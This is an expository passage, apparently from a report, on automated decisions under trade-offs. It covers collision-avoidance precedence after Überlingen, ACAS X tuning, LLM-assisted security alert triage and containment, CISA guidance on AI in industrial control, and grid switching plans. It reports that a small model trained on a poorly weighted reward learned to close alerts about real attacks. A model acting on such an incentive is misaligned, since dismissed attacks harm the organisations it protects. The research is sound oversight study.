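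The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* concludes that both crews followed the procedures they had been taught. This slightly oversimplifies the Tupolev crew's situation, because their manual also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory. Once the controller had ordered a descent and TCAS had advised a climb, the crew could not follow all of their manual. The pilots had never practised this situation, since their airline had no simulator equipped with TCAS.

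### Why nobody could adjudicate

Both instructions were meant to separate the aircraft vertically. An adjudicator would have had to find out which one was compatible with what the Boeing was doing, and nobody had both the information and the time to do that.

The controller did not know that TCAS had issued advisories, because it did not send them to the ground. The Zurich radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, and the Boeing's descent showed clearly only in the update eight seconds before the collision. By then the controller had turned back to a delayed Airbus on the other screen. The Boeing crew's radio report overlapped with a call from that Airbus.

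The Tupolev's copilot twice questioned the descent, and the controller's second order cut the discussion short. The crew had probably seen the Boeing's lights, but the BFU found that at night, without visual reference points, pilots could not judge its altitude or flight path accurately enough to settle the matter.

TCAS is designed for pilots who start to respond within five seconds. At the usual advised rate of 1,500 feet a minute, an aircraft climbs or descends 25 feet a second, so every ten seconds of discussion reduces the potential separation by 250 feet. The pilots would have needed to ask the controller, who would have needed to ask the other crew, all within 36 seconds and with time left to manoeuvre.

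Russia argued in a dissenting statement, published in the BFU's appendices, that the Boeing crew had a real chance to avoid the collision because they shared a radio frequency with the Tupolev and heard the orders to descend. But the Boeing's pilots would have had to treat radio calls to another aircraft as grounds for abandoning an advisory they were trained to obey. Two crews improvising separately could just as easily have chosen the same direction again.

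### The rule that put the onboard advisory first

A priority order fixed in advance removes the need for adjudication, as long as everyone uses the same one. This collision would probably have been prevented if both crews had put TCAS first or both had put the controller first. With TCAS first, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended, and a simulation cited in Switzerland's statement showed that this would have separated them safely. With the controller first, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev, on the path it actually flew, would have passed about 1,100 feet below.

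However, there are good reasons to prefer TCAS to the controller. TCAS issues an advisory only when ordinary separation has failed or is about to, so the controller's picture of the situation is least reliable then. According to a safety notice reported by the news site FlightGlobal, the controller's radar also updates more slowly and less accurately than TCAS, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. TCAS units in two aircraft also coordinate, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. A controller's order to one aircraft can undo that arrangement without anyone realising.

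Before 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the rules for international flights, had no binding provision on which instruction pilots should follow. However, in training guidance sent to governments in 1997, it had said that pilots should follow the advisory. It also warned that a crew that ignores an advisory restricts the options available to the other aircraft's system and leaves that aircraft less protected than if the first had carried no ACAS.

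The danger was also known from experience. In January 2001, two large airliners nearly collided over Japan after a crew followed the controller instead of the advisory, and people on board were injured. The report on that incident came out eleven days after the Überlingen collision. ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter to governments dated 30 August, asked them to make sure pilots followed advisories even against a controller's instructions. On 1 October, the BFU formally recommended a binding rule.

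ICAO amended its operating procedures in May 2003 (ICAO, *Historical and Future Role of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, 2003). The new text, in ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services*, requires pilots to "follow the RA [resolution advisory] even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre, and never to manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the RA. A related change, effective 27 November 2003, required airlines' operations manuals to cover collision avoidance and the use of ACAS (ICAO, *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)*, 2003). European Union rules also require pilots to manoeuvre in the direction the advisory indicates, even if a controller has ordered the opposite (SKYbrary, *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA*).

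Warnings of a stall, dangerous wind or approaching ground take precedence over ACAS advisories, which take precedence over the controller's instructions. Pilots may also disregard an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path, and its pilots become responsible for keeping it apart from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre until the conflict is over.

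### How often pilots comply

A priority order helps only if people act on it. Eurocontrol's *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022) used radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace and found that pilots often fly advisories incorrectly. According to a summary by IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, pilots followed only 38% of advisories correctly over 12 months, and in 34% of cases they manoeuvred in the opposite direction.

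Pilots did worst on "climb" and "descend" advisories, the kind issued at Überlingen. FlightGlobal reported that correct responses to these never exceeded 30%, however long the advisory lasted. About half the pilots failed to reach the required vertical speed, even though the analysis allowed a generous margin, and up to 22% of responses were in the opposite direction.

Radar shows where an aircraft went but not why, so the 62% of responses counted as incorrect includes slow or weak responses as well as deliberate refusals. SKYbrary's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* notes that the study did not examine the reasons, and Eurocontrol concedes that it could not directly determine whether safety suffered. Still, the results usefully complement the research on automation bias, because these pilots often failed to carry out advice that their rules told them to follow,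 whereas the radiologists in the mammogram experiment accepted too much bad advice.

One remedy is to make the correct response easier. Airbus offers a function that uses the autopilot and flight director (the display that guides a pilot's steering) to help crews follow an advisory, and another that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace. Another remedy is to show airlines their own compliance records, and the airline association IATA planned to add compliance indicators to its data dashboard in 2025.

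### ACAS X and the price of an alert

In US data, more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal operations, and about half arise when one aircraft passes another with a planned vertical gap of 500 feet. These alerts are hard to remove without creating new problems elsewhere because TCAS projects each aircraft's path in a straight line and then applies a large collection of handwritten rules. Version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes.

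ICAO's experts considered giving TCAS more information about what each aircraft was supposed to be doing, to reduce unnecessary alerts. They rejected the idea because an error in that information could make the controller's separation and the onboard system fail at the same time. They accepted more alerts to keep the two layers independent.

Engineers developing the successor system, ACAS X, state how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and how undesirable each outcome is, rather than writing the rules by hand. A computer then works out the best advisory for each situation. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes the system's design and tuning at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The method is optimisation, not machine learning in the modern sense, because the system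 does not learn from its own flights.

The mathematical framework is a Markov decision process, a model of a series of decisions under uncertainty. It has a set of states (here, the positions and velocities of the aircraft), a set of actions (the possible advisories, or none), a probability of moving from each state to each other state after each action, and a cost for each step. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the aircraft got there. The lowest expected total cost from a state s onwards is

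J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · J(s′) ]

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The computer can solve this with dynamic programming, which starts at the end of an encounter, where the costs are known, and works backwards.

To illustrate this calculation with made-up numbers, suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 50. If the system alerts now, a 0.1% chance of a near-collision remains, so the expected penalty is 50 + 10 = 60. If it waits a few seconds, there is an 80% chance that the other aircraft levels off and no alert is needed. In the other 20% of cases, the system must alert late, which leaves a 1% chance of a near-collision and an expected penalty of 50 + 100 = 150. The expected penalty for waiting is therefore 0.2 × 150 = 30, which is lower than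 60, so the table entry for this state is "no alert yet".

Waiting, rather than alerting immediately, doubles the risk of a near-collision from 0.1% to 0.2% but avoids four alerts out of five. The two choices have equal expected penalties when the penalty for a near-collision is 40,000, the same as for 800 alerts. If it is higher, the system should alert immediately. The designers are therefore using a weighted sum, with the penalties as implicit weights.

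The real cost function has many more terms. Besides near-collisions, it penalizes starting an alert, strengthening it (asking for a faster climb or descent) and reversing its direction, and it gives a small reward for ending the alert. It also has hard constraints that prevent two aircraft from receiving advisories in the same direction.

The computer does this optimisation on the ground and stores the results in a lookup table. In flight, ACAS X estimates the state once a second and looks up the advisory. Because sensors are imperfect, the estimate consists of several possible states, each weighted by how likely it is, whereas TCAS uses a single best estimate.

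### Nine rounds of tuning

Holland and her co-authors report nine rounds of changes to the costs over fifteen months. After each round, they compared ACAS X with TCAS, using millions of simulated encounters to measure safety and more than 100,000 recorded encounters from 21 busy US terminal areas to measure disruption.

The main safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The risk ratio was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for the last version of ACAS X. For every 1,000 near mid-air collisions that would happen without a system, about 36 would happen with TCAS and 15 with that version of ACAS X.

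All nine versions were much safer than TCAS by this measure, so most of the work went into making the alerts tolerable. The first three versions issued fewer alerts overall but more of the disruptive alerts to climb or descend. The first version also reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS and issued 54% more advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude. In one encounter, it reversed its advisory ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict.

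To correct this behaviour, the engineers raised the general penalty for an alert and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the advised speed. This steered the system towards milder advisories, such as levelling off. They also raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite, which turned a preference into a hard constraint.

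The last version issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS and 53% fewer advisories to cross altitudes. The paper's abstract and summary table give a 59% reduction in total alerts, but its discussion of results gives 50%, although both compare the last version with TCAS. The reductions it lists for individual terminal areas range from 43% to 67%, so either figure is plausible. The paper also gives two figures for the reduction in reversals, 65% in the table and 68% in the text.

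ACAS X did worse than TCAS on one measure. It strengthened its advisories 6% more often, because it starts with the mildest advisory that seems safe and issues a stronger one if the gap between the aircraft keeps shrinking. The team had required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every measure, so accepting this increase was a judgement about which measures mattered most.

These are simulation results, and the safety figures assume a standard model of how pilots respond. If real pilots respond correctly to only 38% of advisories, the true risk ratios of both systems could be considerably higher. The comparison between the systems may be more reliable than the absolute figures, although that depends on whether pilots respond to both in the same way. Fewer false alarms might make pilots more willing to comply, but the simulations cannot test this.

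### Who chooses the costs

In 2002, the pilots had to weigh the two instructions themselves. The people who write international procedures have since made that judgement through the precedence rule, and the designers of ACAS X make another part of it when they set the penalties for unnecessary alerts and near-collisions. A pilot who receives an ACAS X advisory does not know how many unnecessary alerts the designers were prepared to accept to prevent one near-collision.

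This resembles the arrangement that Hayes and colleagues criticised, in which engineers guess the weights on other people's behalf. But the Lincoln Laboratory team examined how the system behaved, ranked the faults and adjusted the weights until the behaviour was acceptable. Team members inspected hundreds of encounters individually and flew some versions in a simulator. Pilots had also helped set the goals through their complaints about reversals and altitude crossings during the early development of TCAS.

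The engineers could replay a bad encounter, try another cost and check its effects on thousands of other cases. Pilots cannot do this in the cockpit, where they meet few advisories and have only seconds for each. However, a poorly chosen cost affects every aircraft that carries the table, while one pilot's poor judgement affects only the aircraft nearby.

### When the advisory is wrong

In a letter to *Flight International*, Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, called the BFU's proposal for mandatory compliance misguided. He argued that a mandatory manoeuvre must be known to work, and that the TCAS algorithms fail in some conflicts among several aircraft, perhaps even among three. For example, a climb away from one aircraft might lead towards a second one above. TCAS also cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, the radio device that answers its signals,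 so the second aircraft might not appear on the display.

Ladkin believes the Tupolev crew thought it was in a three-aircraft conflict. The crew could see the Boeing on the left of its display when the controller reported traffic at 36,000 feet on the right. Russia adds in its statement that by then the Tupolev had descended to 35,500 feet, with traffic reportedly above it, and could no longer follow the advisory to climb. But the mistaken report came 17 seconds after that advisory, when the crew had already decided to obey the controller, so it may explain why the Tupolev kept descending but not why it started.

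Ladkin also asks why TCAS did not reverse its advisories once both aircraft were descending. A reversal required, among other things, that the aircraft already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and these two descended almost level with each other. The BFU explains that the conditions existed to prevent frequent reversals, which would make pilots distrust the system. Ladkin's criticism is fair, because the condition blocked a reversal when one crew had disobeyed its advisory and the other needed a new one. In 2005, RTCA, a US standards body, published a safety analysis of a proposed change to the reversal logic.

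The ICAO rule leaves room for a wrong advisory. Besides the exception for danger to the aircraft, it retains a clause under which nothing in the procedures prevents pilots from using their "best judgement and full authority" to avoid a collision. The BFU had criticised this clause in the earlier text, arguing that it gave pilots a freedom TCAS could not accommodate. In the investigators' view, pilots may keep the final decision in principle but have no better information than TCAS to base it on.

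The simulations by Holland and colleagues allow a rough test of that view. For every 1,000 near-collisions that would happen without TCAS, it prevents about 981 (failing in 1.90% of cases) and causes about 16 new ones (1.62%). Even if pilots could recognise and avoid all 16, they would lose that gain if they also rejected more than about 1.6% of the advisories that would have saved them, assuming each such rejection led to a near-collision. It is hard to believe that anyone could be that selective at night in half a minute.

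That calculation supports compliance as the general rule, but it is weak evidence about conflicts among three aircraft, which are rare enough that TCAS could perform badly in them without much effect on the average. ACAS X includes a method for handling several threats at once, but the tuning study reports no separate risk ratio for such encounters. Ladkin's demand for more analysis is therefore reasonable even if pilots should normally obey the advisory. Engineers can do that analysis before a flight, when they are not limited to 36 seconds.

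## Cyberattack response: containment against keeping services running

Many organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches their computers for attacks. Its analysts read logs, alerts and records of network traffic, decide which alerts are real, and work out how far an attacker has got. They then contain the attack, or stop it from spreading, for example by ending a program, cutting a machine off from the network, or isolating part of the network. Software helps at every stage, but *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* notes that the work still relies heavily on manual effort.

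Cutting off a machine also cuts off the people who use it. Disconnecting one laptop may interrupt one employee's work for an afternoon, while losing a server that checks everybody's password can stop a whole company from working. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a company's files and demand payment for the key. Much of the harm is lost service, so a defender who isolates too many machines can cause the same harm sooner and on a larger scale.

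### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel through 5,500 miles of pipe and supplies about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the company's office network and told the control-room supervisor. Without using AI, the supervisor ordered the whole pipeline to stop. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and finished by 6:10, according to written testimony by Joseph Blount, the chief executive.

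The supervisor could halt operations without asking anyone. Blount explained in an interview published by the broadcaster WGBH (2021) that every Colonial employee has "stop work authority", the right to halt operations when they see a risk. Because the company had granted this authority in advance, the supervisor only had to judge whether there was a risk.

The ransom note was in the office network. A separate network controlled the pipeline, and at 5 a.m. nobody could tell the supervisor whether the attackers had reached it. A month later, Blount told senators that even a "one percent chance" that they had reached it justified the shutdown. The hearing record, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), also shows that the company probably did not know for days. By the time of the hearing, investigators had found no evidence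 that the attackers had entered the control network.

Taken literally, a 1% threshold means that a compromised control network would be at least 100 times as bad as a shutdown. Blount probably meant something closer to a hard constraint, under which the company runs the pipeline only when it believes that doing so is safe, whatever the consequences of stopping.

The pipeline, which normally moves about 100 million gallons a day, did not restart until the following Wednesday afternoon. One senator said nearly 16,000 petrol stations were without fuel. The pipeline took 15 minutes to stop and five days to restart, so the supervisor's order was much easier to carry out than to reverse.

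The precaution caused only part of this delay. The attack had damaged office systems that Colonial needed to run the pipeline safely, so some interruption might have been unavoidable even with a clean control network. The company also had to rule out a physical attack, and its staff drove more than 29,000 miles along the route looking for damage.

Poor preparation may have made the outage worse. Crews ran small portions of the pipeline by hand, but Colonial judged that repairing the office systems would be quicker than running all of it that way. In May 2022, the US pipeline safety regulator alleged that the company's failure to plan for a manual restart had contributed to the national impact, and proposed a penalty of $986,400 (Luczak, in *PHMSA Issues $1MM Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline*). If the allegation is right, better planning could have reduced the disruption caused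 by containment. A company that can restart by hand can also justify shutting down on weaker evidence, because the shutdown would do less harm.

Blount also decided that evening to negotiate with the attackers, and the company paid them $4.4 million the next day. He knew that the FBI discourages such payments because they encourage more attacks, but he wanted every available means of restoring the fuel supply. He did not yet know how much of the network the attack had affected. Colonial had trained its staff for decades to stop work when they saw a threat, but its emergency plan did not cover ransoms, so Blount, as chief executive, had to decide without a rule to apply. The decryption key he bought worked imperfectly, and a month later the company was still restoring finance systems.

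### When software may act before a person looks

Automated response tools face the same choice as the supervisor many times a day, usually with less at stake. They can isolate a machine immediately or leave it running until an analyst has looked at it. The right choice depends on the machine, as a simple calculation shows.

Let p be the probability that an alert reflects a real attack, ℓ the loss per minute while a real attack continues, and d the cost per minute of having the machine offline. Suppose that an analyst will give a correct verdict in t minutes and can undo an isolation instantly. Isolating the machine during the wait costs d·t. Leaving it running has an expected cost of p·ℓ·t. The software should therefore isolate first if

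p > d / ℓ

The following figures are invented, with the same loss per minute from an attack in each case:

| Machine | Cost offline per minute (d) | Attack loss per minute (ℓ) | Isolate before review if |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employee's laptop | 1 | 100 | p is above 1% |
| Shared file server | 50 | 100 | p is above 50% |
| Payment system | 200 | 100 | Never |

A single confidence threshold would be wrong for at least two of the three machines. No level of confidence justifies isolating the payment system before review, because each minute offline does more harm than a minute of the attack.

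Actions that nobody can undo need a much higher threshold. Suppose that the software proposes to erase the laptop's disk, which holds unsaved work worth 10,000, and that a real attack would require erasing it anyway. Erasing it before review is worthwhile only if

p·ℓ·t > d·t + (1 − p) × 10,000

With a wait of 30 minutes, p must exceed 77%, compared with 1% for isolating the same laptop. The threshold now also depends on the length of the wait, and falls to about 26% if the analyst needs five hours.

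This is why some approval rules depend on how far an action reaches and whether it can be undone. Such a rule might let software isolate a laptop on its own, but require an analyst's approval to isolate a shared server and a manager's approval to erase anything. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from simulated attacks, recommending automatic action only in a narrow set of "high-confidence, low-blast-radius cases", where the blast radius is the amount of the system that an action affects.

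Organisations also need to check that an action they classify as reversible really is. Colonial's shutdown would have looked reversible on paper.

### Automatic containment in a simulated company

Jérémy Canale built a simulated company with 200 employees, 343 employee computers, and 23 services running on another 166 machines. The design follows Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. The simulator produces ordinary work, 26 types of attack, and legitimate activity that looks like an attack, such as an engineer using emergency access during an outage. In the run used to test containment, detection software reduced about 422,500 logged events a day to 4,732 suspicious signals and then to 85 alerts.

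A language model read each alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background facts such as whether the employee was on call. It returned a verdict of malicious, benign or needs review, with a confidence from 0 to 1. Canale then compared policies for acting on these verdicts, using the 73 attacks in one simulated two-day run. Under the first policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under the second, the system immediately isolated the suspect account or machine if the verdict was malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8, closed the alert if the verdict was benign, and sent every other alert to a person.

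| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 of 73 | 17 of 73 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

If each review takes ten minutes, 76 reviews would take almost 13 hours a day and six would take one hour. Automatic containment was also about 20 minutes faster at the median, but the two medians cover different attacks because each includes only the attacks that its policy contained. Both policies missed many attacks because the detection software raised alerts for only 39 of the 73.

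Automatic containment stopped 15 fewer attacks, probably mainly because of the model's benign verdicts. In a related test on the same run, two of Google's Gemini models closed about 90% of the false alarms but also left 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks without any open alert. Closing an alert favours continuity, since the suspect machine keeps running. When the attack is real, the error is hard to notice because no user complains about it.

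Users do complain about the opposite error. The automatic policy took 16 actions a day, and two of them hit innocent targets, such as an engineer working on an incident. Isolating that engineer could prolong an outage unrelated to any attack. A third policy, which required a confidence of at least 0.95, took 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrongful. The stricter threshold avoided 0.7 wrongful isolations a day but also stopped automating about 1.3 correct ones. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrongful isolation does nearly twice as much harm as delaying a correct one.

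### Limiting what the model may close

In a separate experiment, Canale put fixed rules around the model. The measure here was the number of attacks that still had an alert in the analysts' queue, not the number contained, so the results are not directly comparable with those above. The system handled alerts in four steps:

1. Rare and severe signals went straight to analysts.
2. Any other alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more also went to analysts, without the model reading it.
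3. The model read the remaining alerts and could close one only with a benign verdict and a confidence of at least 0.9.
4. Every alert that the model did not close went to analysts.

The first two steps are hard constraints, because no verdict from the model can close the alerts they cover. Over three simulated two-day runs, the detection software found 127 of 209 attacks. The fixed rules sent 102 of these to analysts, so only 25 depended on the model's verdict. Gemini 4 missed none of the 25, and it reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

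The model still wrongly closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but in every case another alert about the same attack stayed open. The other alerts existed because the detection software in this experiment linked related accounts, machines and services, and so raised alerts on several of them for a single attack.

Canale attributes most of the improvement to this better detection software. In one run, Gemini 4 kept 37% of attacks in the queue with simpler detection software and 67% with the linked kind, with 3.3 false alarms a day in both cases. The confidence requirement in step 3 kept four more attacks in the queue across the three runs, but added 2.5 false alarms a day. Applying the risk limit before the model read an alert, instead of afterwards, cut calls to the model by 19%. It changed no decisions, because the same limit would have overruled the model anyway.

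Gemini 4 did not repeat its perfect score on three new runs, losing four of the 23 attacks that depended on it. Detection was a larger weakness, and rules about closing alerts cannot help with attacks that never cause an alert. The system found 113 of 128 attacks of the types that Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types.

The confidence requirement also fails if the stated confidence carries no information. Canale tried replacing Gemini with a small model trained for the task, which gave every answer a confidence of 0.9 because all its training examples used that value. Every benign verdict therefore passed the test in step 3, and one version of the model missed 15 of the 25 attacks.

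Further training of the small model shows how a designer can set a threshold without meaning to. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and 0 for sending it to review. For a real attack, it lost 1 point for closing the alert and earned 0.5 for sending it to review. If an alert has a probability p of being an attack, the expected rewards are

- for closing it: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
- for sending it to review: 0.5p

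Closing an alert earns more reward whenever p, the probability that the alert is a real attack, is below 0.4. Few security managers would agree to discard an alert with a 39% chance of being a real attack, but this reward encourages it. Before the further training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about types of attack it had not seen. After six training runs with versions of this reward, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them.

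Canale suggests the 0.4 threshold as a possible cause but does not claim to have proved it. Raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15, helped in one run but not in another. When the model had seen every attack type in training, the same kind of further training reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16%.

### A company with 49 attacks a day

All these figures come from one author's simulator, and the containment results from a single two-day run. The simulated analyst in that comparison is modeled as a set of random delays, so real analysts who make mistakes would contain fewer attacks than the table shows.

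The most serious problem with using the figures is the unrealistic number of attacks. The 200 simulated employees face about 49 a day, which Canale acknowledges is far more than a real company would. This makes automatic containment look much more accurate than it would be in practice. In the simulation, 14 of 16 daily actions hit real attacks. If attacks were 100 times rarer and legitimate activity stayed the same, the system would take about 0.14 correct actions a day and still take two wrongful ones, so more than 90% of its actions would hit innocent targets.

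The simulated company also keeps complete logs and can link every account to its owner and devices, so Canale describes the positive results as best cases. The detection software did much worse on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team had carried out practice attacks. Even when allowed 100 false alarms a day, it found the team's activity only once.

Field data on wrongful containment would have to come from organisations that record each automatic isolation, whether the suspicion was correct, and how much work the isolation interrupted. Canale's study has no such records, so its rate of two wrongful actions in 16 does not predict the rate at any real company and could be much too low.

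### Agents that plan the whole response

Some researchers want a language model to plan the entire response as well as judge alerts. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) describes a model trained to do this that is small enough to run on ordinary hardware. It reads the logs, proposes several actions, predicts the recovery after each, and chooses the action with the shortest predicted recovery. If later alerts differ from its predictions, it revises its theory of the attack and plans again. On incident logs from earlier research, it recovered up to 23% faster than leading general-purpose models.

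The agent tracks recovery with six yes-or-no questions: whether the response has contained the attack, established its extent, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, strengthened the system against a repeat, and restored service. Its objective is to reach six yeses in the least total time:

minimise J = Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)

Here c(sₜ, aₜ) is the number of minutes action aₜ takes when the recovery is in state sₜ. Isolating a machine may take a few seconds and a full scan about half an hour.

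This objective measures how long recovery takes but not how much stops working in the meantime. Isolating one server scores the same as isolating an entire office if both take five seconds and the remaining steps take equally long. One remedy would be to multiply each minute by the value of the services offline during it, but someone would then have to estimate those values, as with the weights in any weighted sum.

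One sample plan for responding to ransomware on a single server is to disconnect the server, search for other infected machines, copy the disk as evidence, erase it, upgrade every server to a modern operating system, and restore the data from a backup. Disconnecting the server is quick to undo, but erasing the disk is irreversible and upgrading every server affects far more than the infected one, so an organisation would most want human approval for those two steps.

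*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* takes the opposite approach by requiring agents to account for lost service when they justify containment. The test network imitates Colonial's, including the weak separation between office and control systems. AI agents do all the work, including recommending containment, and people only supervise. The benchmark is still a design, so it provides no evidence yet on how well agents handle the trade-off.

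Colonial's case also shows how hard such recommendations are to grade. Investigators later found no sign of attackers in the control network, so a grader who knew this might mark a complete shutdown as excessive, even though the supervisor did not know it at the time. The benchmark restricts agents to what the original security team could observe, and a fair answer key for containment would have to be based on the same information.

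### Guidance for industrial plants

Mistakes can injure people when computers control physical systems such as pumps, dams or chemical processes. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies published voluntary guidance on using AI in these systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers all such uses, including maintenance and process control as well as security. It states, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety."

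The guidance treats systems that only make recommendations differently from those that control equipment. Engineers can pass recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. Systems that act directly need more caution because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. CISA advises plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

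Where AI changes the control logic, the guidance suggests bringing in a person when a safety threshold is crossed, another sensor gives a worrying reading, or the equipment changes state. These are better triggers than the model's own confidence, which can't help identify errors if it is 0.9 for every answer. A separate vibration sensor, for example, can detect a fault that the model has missed.

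Human involvement takes time. Colonial took more than an hour after discovering the ransom note to stop completely, even though the supervisor had full authority to act. Too many alerts add to the delay. The guidance warns that false alarms can cause unnecessary downtime, distract operators and lead them to make further errors. It therefore recommends that plants compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Canale's company faces so many attacks that this comparison looks far too favourable there.

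Plants should also set performance limits below which they switch from AI to conventional automation or manual control. This works only if somebody still knows how to run the equipment, and the agencies warn that reliance on AI can erode those skills. Colonial had a similar problem without AI. Blount told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the company could run parts of the pipeline by hand in 2021 only because it still employed the last of the workers who had once done so routinely. Many of the others had retired.

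## Power-grid control rooms: choosing among trade-offs with limited attention

Transmission grids carry high-voltage electricity from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to the regional networks that supply homes and businesses. Companies such as TenneT in the Netherlands, Elia in Belgium, 50Hertz in Germany and RTE in France run these grids from control rooms. Like the staff of Colonial Pipeline, the operators there have to protect equipment without interrupting supply, but they can often plan a day ahead.

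### Congestion and its remedies

A line overheats if it carries too much power for too long. Congestion occurs when the flow on a line approaches or exceeds its limit. Operators cannot simply send the power by another route, because electricity spreads over all available paths. They have two main remedies.

Grid operators can relieve a bottleneck through redispatch, which means paying a power station on one side of it to produce less and, usually, another on the far side to produce more. European electricity markets largely ignore the limits of lines within a country, so grid companies often have to correct the result afterwards. Congestion management cost Germany €2.9 billion in 2024, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization Using Accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026).

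The other remedy is switching. Lines meet in substations, where they connect to metal bars called busbars. Opening the switch between two busbars (the coupler) splits the substation into two electrically separate parts and pushes power onto other paths. Switching costs almost nothing, but each operation wears the equipment and carries a small risk of failure or human error. Opening a coupler also leaves the grid less connected than its standard layout, in which all couplers are closed.

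The security margin depends on the N-1 standard, which requires the grid to be able to lose any one component without overloading the rest. Operators therefore look at the flow that would follow the worst single failure. An N-1 loading of 112% means some line would carry 12% more than its limit after that failure, even if nothing is overloaded now.

Operators facing an N-1 loading of 112% can pay for redispatch, switch to a less familiar layout, or accept the risk until demand changes. These choices conflict because power moved off one line must fit within the limits of others, so a larger margin usually requires more money or more switching. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis based on observation at TenneT, reports that operators may temporarily accept an N-1 loading of 100% to 120%, so the limit is a little flexible in practice.

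### TenneT's list of plans

TenneT uses a tool called GridOptions that gives operators several switching plans for the next day instead of a single recommendation. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which covered nine controllable substations. The software calculates line loadings for a huge number of layouts, searches for good sequences of them, and selects 20 to 30 varied plans. A dashboard shows the worst loading, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers for each hour. The developers describe GridOptions as AI, but this version used search and optimisation, not machine learning.

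A more recent method finds every Pareto-optimal trade-off within set limits. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, use four objectives from TenneT's practice, all of which a good plan should keep low:

- the highest N-1 loading on any line in any hour
- the largest number of extra busbars that open couplers create at any one time
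- the number of times the layout changes during the day
- the number of hours spent away from the standard layout

The tested part of the Dutch grid had between about 20,000 and 39,000 possible layouts in each hour, which allows roughly 10¹⁰⁶ different plans for a day. No computer could check them individually. The researchers' "block algorithm" avoids this by treating consecutive hours with the same layout as one block:

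1. It takes the N-1 loading of every layout in every hour, which other software has calculated beforehand.
2. For each of the 300 possible blocks in a day, it finds the lowest loading that any single layout can maintain throughout the block.
3. It goes through the ways of dividing the day into blocks, up to a maximum number of changes. A plan's loading is that of its worst block.
4. It repeats this for each permitted number of extra busbars and each choice of blocks that use the standard layout.
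5. It removes every result that another result matches or beats on all four objectives.

A day with one change of layout can be divided in only 23 ways, while a day with five changes can be divided in 33,649. The algorithm took less than three minutes on one highly congested day, not counting the loading calculations in step 1. It found 83 distinct trade-offs, and 163.8 million plans could achieve them.

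On that day the standard layout had an N-1 loading of at least 100% in every hour, with a peak of 144%, so any plan that used it even for an hour failed to stay below 100%. Only 14 of the 83 trade-offs avoided it all day, so an operator who insisted on staying below 100% had at most 14 to consider. One of the available plans needed only one layout change, while another used five to reduce the loading to about 80%.

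An approximate search can miss such plans without anyone noticing. Groeneveld and colleagues also ran an evolutionary algorithm for 30 minutes. This kind of algorithm repeatedly alters and recombines promising plans. The best version found nine of the 83 trade-offs, none of which stayed below 100%. An operator with only that list might have paid for redispatch that switching could have avoided.

Even the complete list accounts for only four objectives, which do not include redispatch cost or the number of individual switches that each layout change requires. The model treats forecasts as certain, and its simplified flow calculations do not check voltage or stability. An operator still has to test the chosen plan in a more detailed simulation.

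### How a weighted sum misses a good plan

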